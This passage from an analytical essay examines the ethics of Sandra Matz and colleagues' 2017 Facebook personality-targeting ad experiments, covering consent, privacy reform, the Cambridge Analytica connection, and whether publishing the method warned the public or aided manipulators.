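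The design also made consent impossible. The researchers could have recruited volunteers through Facebook ads, as the 2015 paper recommends for other studies, and then shown them the messages, but this would have lost the natural setting that was the point of the experiment. They could perhaps have used a second round of ads to tell the same audiences about the study, but these would have missed some people and come too late for anyone to refuse. Ethics committees can waive consent when a study carries little risk and asking for consent would make it impracticable. That is a better justification than anonymity, but the paper on the experiment does not state whether the committee relied on it.

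There is a good case that the study posed little risk to the people in it. Matz and her co-authors chose consumer products because they considered them "relatively uncontroversial from an ethical point of view". Facebook users expect advertising, and companies routinely compare versions of an ad without asking anyone. Without the study, the same people would have seen other ads in the same places. The worst likely outcome was an unneeded purchase or a game installed on a phone, and matching ads to personality led very few people to do either. A study of the paper's own example of a harmful use, casino ads aimed at people prone to gambling, would have been much harder to defend.

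Even so, an ordinary advertiser wants to sell a product, whereas these researchers wanted to learn whether they could influence people through their personalities. The Psychometrics Centre's rules for organizations that use its prediction tools begin: "Nobody should have predictions made about them without their prior informed consent." The ad experiments sorted people by personality without asking them. The ads worked only to the extent that the researchers guessed correctly about the people who saw them, which weakens the possible objection that this was a guess about a group and not a prediction about any individual. The experiments probably harmed almost nobody, but they fell short of the standard the Centre set for others.

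### What Matz's later views imply

In their 2020 privacy paper, Matz, Ruth Appel and Kosinski call "notice and consent" outdated. Notice and consent is the usual practice of describing data use in terms and conditions and treating a click as permission. In *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting* (2019), a summary for LSE Business Review, they explain that most people cannot make an informed choice because they don't know what their data can reveal. Someone who shares location data, for example, may not realize that it can hold clues to depression or income.

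In their 2020 paper "Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting," Matz, Ruth Appel and Michal Kosinski prefer the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which asks whether a use of data fits the setting and purpose for which the person shared it. They cite a 2018 Pew survey in which 75% of social media users accepted targeting for event recommendations but only 37% for political messages. They propose, among other things, replacing opt-out with opt-in consent for each use, and perhaps banning psychological targeting in political campaigns. In her 2023 essay, Matz adds that no one has time to police every company that holds their data. She proposes data trusts or cooperatives, small organizations that would manage their members' data and be legally required to act in their interest.

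By these standards, myPersonality does fairly well on collection. Users had to opt in, and because they answered the personality questions themselves, they knew that the researchers would learn their scores. They were less able to foresee what researchers could do by combining those scores with their Likes, because Kosinski and Stillwell published their evidence that Likes could predict intimate traits in 2013, after the app had closed. If notice and consent is too weak to protect today's users, the same applies to myPersonality's users. A data trust might have helped after collection by checking who had access and letting users withdraw once the app was gone.

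The consent problem is worse in the ad experiments. In the LSE article, Matz, Appel and Kosinski say that a person may be happy to share interests on Facebook but might not agree to a model inferring intimate psychological traits from those Likes. Something close to this happened to the woman who liked "Stargate" and then saw an ad for introverts. Matz and her co-authors mention their earlier advertising research in the same article but do not discuss whether the people in it would have agreed to such inferences.

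## Whether publishing the method warns the public or helps manipulators

Anyone who read the 2017 paper could learn how to find introverts on Facebook. Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell explained how they scored Likes for personality, named some of the Likes they used and put the full lists in a supplement. They also published the cost of each sale and the return on investment for the beauty ads. A manipulator could read all this as instructions for the method and a reason to use it. Before the paper appeared in November 2017, consultants selling personality targeting could show clients little more than small laboratory studies. Afterwards they could cite experiments on 3.7 million people, published in a leading scientific journal. Advertisers can also try a published method within days, while a legislature may need years to restrict it.

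The criticism was scattered, and most of it concerned Kosinski. Twitter users attacked him over the paper on the day it appeared, as Morgan (2018) reported in *Michal Kosinski*, a profile for Times Higher Education. A month later, in the blog post *Digital mass persuasion via psychological targeting*, the biologist Deric Bownds (2017) quoted the paper's summary and wrote that society was heading "full-tilt towards a plutocracy" that would manipulate the masses with such technologies. He objected to the technology, not to the decision to publish. The philosopher Tamsin Shaw came closer to criticizing publication in March 2018, when she urged readers in *The New Military-Industrial Complex of Big Data Psy-Ops* (Shaw, 2018) to question behavioral research that "enables" governments and companies to develop techniques for psychological warfare.

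The psychologist Alexander Todorov made the point about certification when discussing Kosinski's attempts to predict sexual orientation and political views from photographs of faces, studies in which Matz had no part. According to VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*, Todorov called the research "incredibly ethically questionable" because it could lend credibility to governments and companies that want to use such tools.

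Approval from an ethics committee does not answer this criticism, because such committees mainly protect the people taking part in a study. In *The study has been approved by the IRB*, the PERVADE team of data ethics researchers made a similar point about the face research, writing that scientists who cite approval from an IRB (an American ethics board) as proof of ethical methods misunderstand what the boards are for.

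### The link to Cambridge Analytica

The best-known charge is that research from Cambridge inspired Cambridge Analytica. A paper that Kosinski and Stillwell published in 2013 with Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research could plausibly have done so, but the ad experiments could not have. Matz did not work on the 2013 paper, which predicted private traits from the Likes of 58,000 volunteers.

According to Morgan, the Guardian reported that in early 2014 Aleksandr Kogan introduced Cambridge Analytica's parent company to the idea of modeling personality from social media. By 2016 Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, was telling audiences that the firm based its method on the Big Five personality traits. One of his examples was a gun-rights ad that used an image of a burglary and was aimed at neurotic and conscientious people.

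Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus made Cambridge Analytica's connection to Kosinski famous in December 2016 with an article for the Swiss publication Das Magazin. Cambridge Analytica told the magazine that it had had no dealings with him and used a different method. Other accounts suggest that there was borrowing. *Shadowy puppet masters or snake oil salesmen?* (Sutton, 2018) quotes a description of Kogan's quiz in The Atlantic as "heavily influenced" by a similar one. Stanford Graduate School of Business says that Cambridge Analytica's founders "adopted similar techniques". Matz said in early 2025, on Guy Kawasaki's podcast *Remarkable People*, that the idea of predicting people's psychology from their profiles originated at Cambridge and "that's where it was taken from".

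The earlier research therefore probably influenced the firm, but perhaps not through publication. Kogan worked at the same university and could have learned the method from colleagues even if the journal article had never appeared.

Matz and colleagues published the ad experiments online on 13 November 2017, a year after Donald Trump's election and too late to play any part in it. In August 2018 the University of South Australia introduced a critique of the experiments by saying they had "inspired" Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which reverses the order of events (UniSA, 2018). Matz and her co-authors cited the Das Magazin story in their paper as an example of how someone could abuse psychological persuasion, but cautioned that it might not be true.

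### How Matz and Kosinski defend the work

In the week after publication, Matz and her co-authors said they had started the research to provide evidence that psychological targeting works. They hoped to show the public, elected officials and business leaders why it mattered. They wrote in an article for Cambridge Judge Business School that open discussion would lead to "policies, regulations and technological counter-measures".

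The paper supports this account of their motives. Matz and her colleagues deliberately tested only uncontroversial consumer products, and they warned in the opening summary that others could use the technique to "covertly exploit weaknesses" in people's character. They also argued that privacy law had a gap. American and European rules focused on telling people how companies gather their data and letting them opt out of tracking. Those rules did not cover the experiments, which collected no data on any individual, yet the ads still sorted people by traits that many would consider private. Two months after publication, Matz called for "a rigorous public debate" about how society should use and regulate the technology.

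Kosinski was more combative. He told Morgan that announcing the flu virus is deadly "doesn't make it deadly", and that he was only trying to warn people. He also compared himself to someone who sets off a bomb in a laboratory to show how much damage it can do. These comparisons are his alone, and the one with the virus is weak. A virus kills people whether or not anyone studies it, but a persuasion technique does nothing until someone uses it, and proof that it works is a reason to use it. Kosinski partly conceded this in the same interview, saying he was "maybe giving some bad guys some bad ideas". In a profile by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), he admitted that his approach involved a paradox, but also accused critics of his face research of shooting the messenger.

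His better argument is that criticism can push research into secrecy. After the outcry over Facebook's experiment with emotions in the News Feed, he predicted that the company would keep running such studies but stop telling anyone. "We just bullied them into silence," he said. If he is right, discouraging academic publication leaves companies knowing more about persuasion than the people they persuade.

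Matz has been more willing to discuss the danger. In her 2023 essay, she wrote that psychological targeting "in the wrong hands, could become a weapon". In a 2025 interview about her book *Mindmasters*, on the investment podcast Top Traders Unplugged, she recalled telling a friend that she sometimes struggled with the tension between believing in her work's benefits and seeing how others might abuse research she was contributing to and "really exploit individuals". She was acknowledging something close to the charge of helping manipulators, not rebutting it. She went on to compare data with the village of 500 people where she grew up, whose inhabitants knew her well enough both to support her and to meddle in her life. She did not explain there why publishing the method would make abuse less likely.

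Matz lists good uses of the method. With a financial technology company, for example, her team matched messages about saving to the personalities of people on low incomes. The team told agreeable people that savings would protect their loved ones. Matz told Rotman Visiting Experts, in *The psychology of data*, that the messages helped people save more. If so, publication has benefits that a warning alone would not, because charities and health services can read the paper too. But covert influence remains a problem even when the intentions are good. In the same interview, Matz said that customers who discovered such a campaign might still feel that the company had acted behind their backs.

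*Mindmasters* pairs risks and benefits throughout, and its last part is about using data to benefit the people it describes. Publishers Weekly's review acknowledged both sides, saying that artificial intelligence monitors internet users "for good and ill", but it called the book an "exposé" and stressed the "disturbing reach" of surveillance. Matz's message to business audiences has been more practical. On the Rotman podcast, she used the beauty campaign to show how companies can influence customers, and repeated the mistaken claim that it had raised clicks as well as purchases. Overstating the results to people who might use the technique lends some weight to the complaint about advertising.

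### What advertisers already knew

In his defense, Kosinski assumes that the people he warns about already had the method. He told Morgan that he was "not the first person who figured it out". He said that Netflix and Facebook were already using more sophisticated methods to reveal personality from digital traces, and that Barack Obama's 2008 campaign had pioneered psychological microtargeting (sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them). These claims are hard to check because companies keep their methods secret.

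Nix's 2016 presentation is firmer evidence, since it shows that a political consultancy was openly selling personality targeting a year before the ad experiments appeared. Hilton had also heard of the idea. Matz told Kawasaki that the company approached the Cambridge researchers while she was still a doctoral student. Customers who chose to connect their social media accounts received a traveler profile and matching recommendations, and Hilton never saw the underlying data. Matz admires the project because it was open and voluntary. But the Cambridge group was supplying the technique to a business before it published the warning, so calling the researchers messengers describes only part of what they did.

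Kosinski's claim that others already knew partly conflicts with the paper's claim to be new. In January 2018 Matz wrote that marketers had used behavioral and demographic data for decades, but that the ability to target people by their fundamental character traits was new. Both claims can be true of different advertisers. The largest platforms may have run private tests, in which case they learned little from the paper. A small retailer or a local campaign had no way to know whether personality targeting was worth the money, so publication would have helped small operators most.

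### What publication added

An imitator in 2017 needed to know which Likes went with which traits. Learning this normally took personality scores from a very large number of Facebook users, which few people had. The supplement listed the Likes for extraversion and openness, with eight and ten for each end of the scale.

The lists were less useful than they sound. Links between Likes and traits can fade, and Matz and her co-authors expected the most obvious ones to last longest. For instance, "Socializing" should keep attracting extraverts. But an advertiser can guess that link without any data, and the entries that were hardest to guess were the most likely to go out of date.

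The paper probably mattered more as an endorsement. The marketing site Mumbrella covered it under the headline *Did a short research paper just unlock Facebook's psychometric blackbox?* But Byron Sharp, a critic of the experiments, said in the UniSA article that there was "no real proof" that such targeting offers anything extra, and advised businesses to be wary of spending large sums on it.

Sharp's objection weakens the ethical criticism as well as the original claim. The smaller the true effect, the less a manipulator gains from the published method and the less urgent the warning. Someone who thinks the experiments prove almost nothing can still accuse Matz and her coauthors of overselling them, but cannot easily also accuse them of helping propagandists. Campaigns that copied the 2017 method are hard to find, though a company that used it would have little reason to say so.

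Language models have since made the old lists nearly irrelevant. When Matz began her research, she needed a dataset of digital traces and test scores to train a model. She told Kawasaki that generative AI had "democratized the entire process", because anyone can now give ChatGPT a person's searches and purchases and ask for a personality profile. The prompts in the 2024 experiments by Matz and colleagues were so simple that keeping them secret would have protected nobody. The paper could still add evidence that the approach works, so the worry about publishing it is again that publication endorses the method.

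### Whether the warning protected anyone

Facebook made Likes private by default within weeks of the 2013 paper on predicting traits. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the research prompted the change. The new setting made it harder for strangers to collect Likes, but it did not stop Kogan's app from collecting data on users' friends the following year. Advertisers could also still target people by interest, which is all the 2017 method required.

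The public paid less attention. Kosinski recalled that when he tried to talk about privacy after the 2013 paper, people wanted to hear why liking curly fries predicted intelligence. He said it was "great" that Cambridge Analytica had boasted about its methods, because this finally made people aware of the risk. The research did help warn the public indirectly. Matz told Kawasaki that she and her colleagues had explained the science to the Swiss journalists who first investigated the firm, and she called this "a point of pride".

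The 2017 paper is hard to credit with any later law, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke four months after the paper was published and dominated the debate. In 2019, Matz, Appel and Kosinski still thought Europe's main privacy law, the GDPR, was unlikely to be enough, according to LSE Business Review's *Rethinking privacy in the age of* (2019).

A warning might instead protect people directly by making them harder to persuade. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Fabio Carrella, Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this with political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. They recruited people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness and used a language model to estimate how well each ad's text would suit them. Each participant rated the persuasiveness of fifteen ads on a five-point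 scale. Ten of the ads matched the participant's openness and five did not. Five of the matched ads, chosen at random, appeared behind a pop-up saying that the ad was probably tailored to the reader. The pop-up stayed on the screen until the participant closed it.

| Study | Participants | Unmatched ads | Matched ads with warning | Matched ads without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
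| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

Matched ads kept most of their advantage in all three studies. The warning lowered their ratings by an estimated 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last was statistically significant (p = 0.046). Carrella and his colleagues concluded that the warning made no meaningful difference, which goes slightly too far because they counted any change below 0.126 points as negligible. The entire advantage of matched ads was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a change they considered negligible could remove more than half of it. The estimates suggest that the warning removed roughly an eighth to a third of the advantage.

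The participants had agreed to take part and knew the targeting used their earlier survey answers, which may have made it seem less sinister. Some may have taken the pop-up as a sign that the ad suited them. A warning might also make people less likely to click on or share an ad, even if they still rate it as persuasive.

More importantly for Matz's defense, the experiment tested a notice attached to an ad. Public knowledge can also work by persuading voters and legislators to restrict the practice for everyone, including people who would ignore the notice. Carrella and his colleagues mention regulation as a possible indirect effect of warnings, but their studies could not measure it.

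Matz has come to doubt that information alone protects people. She told the Rotman podcast that she had become "a lot more pessimistic" about transparency and education, because technology changes too fast for people to keep up. In Columbia Magazine's *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*, she called data literacy necessary but "not sufficient". The original defense was that publishing warns the public, but if informed people cannot protect themselves, a warning is worthwhile mainly when it leads governments or companies to act.

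### Publishing less, or publishing differently

Matz and her co-authors could have withheld the lists of Likes and shared them only with researchers who asked. This would have made the method somewhat harder to copy for a while, but it would also have made it harder to repeat the experiments or check whether "Stargate" and "Computers" picked out introverts. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson could still have made the most serious published criticism, about how Facebook delivered the ads, because they based it on the design and the reported results.

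Leaving out the return on investment would have taken almost nothing away from the science, since the tests of the hypothesis use only the number of people reached, the clicks and the conversions. The financial figures mattered mainly to someone deciding whether to buy such a campaign, so omitting them would have been the least damaging way to make the paper less of an advertisement.

The researchers could also have briefed regulators or Facebook before publication. Computer security researchers often do this when they find a flaw, so that the company can repair it before attackers learn of it. Others could still have checked the results after a delay of a few months. Facebook, however, had no simple bug to fix. Interests reveal personality because personality shapes interests, and the company could have completely prevented this kind of targeting only by giving up a profitable way of selling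 ads. An early briefing would have been more useful to regulators, particularly if the researchers had proposed a specific rule.

Researchers can also study defenses alongside the technique. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that telling people about their own personality made them better at spotting ads aimed at it, though they did not test whether the ads became less persuasive. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) developed a model that could be used in a tool to alert readers to text tailored to their personality. Such work carries a milder form of the same risk, because a campaign could use the model to choose matched ads, as Carrella and his colleagues did for their experiment.
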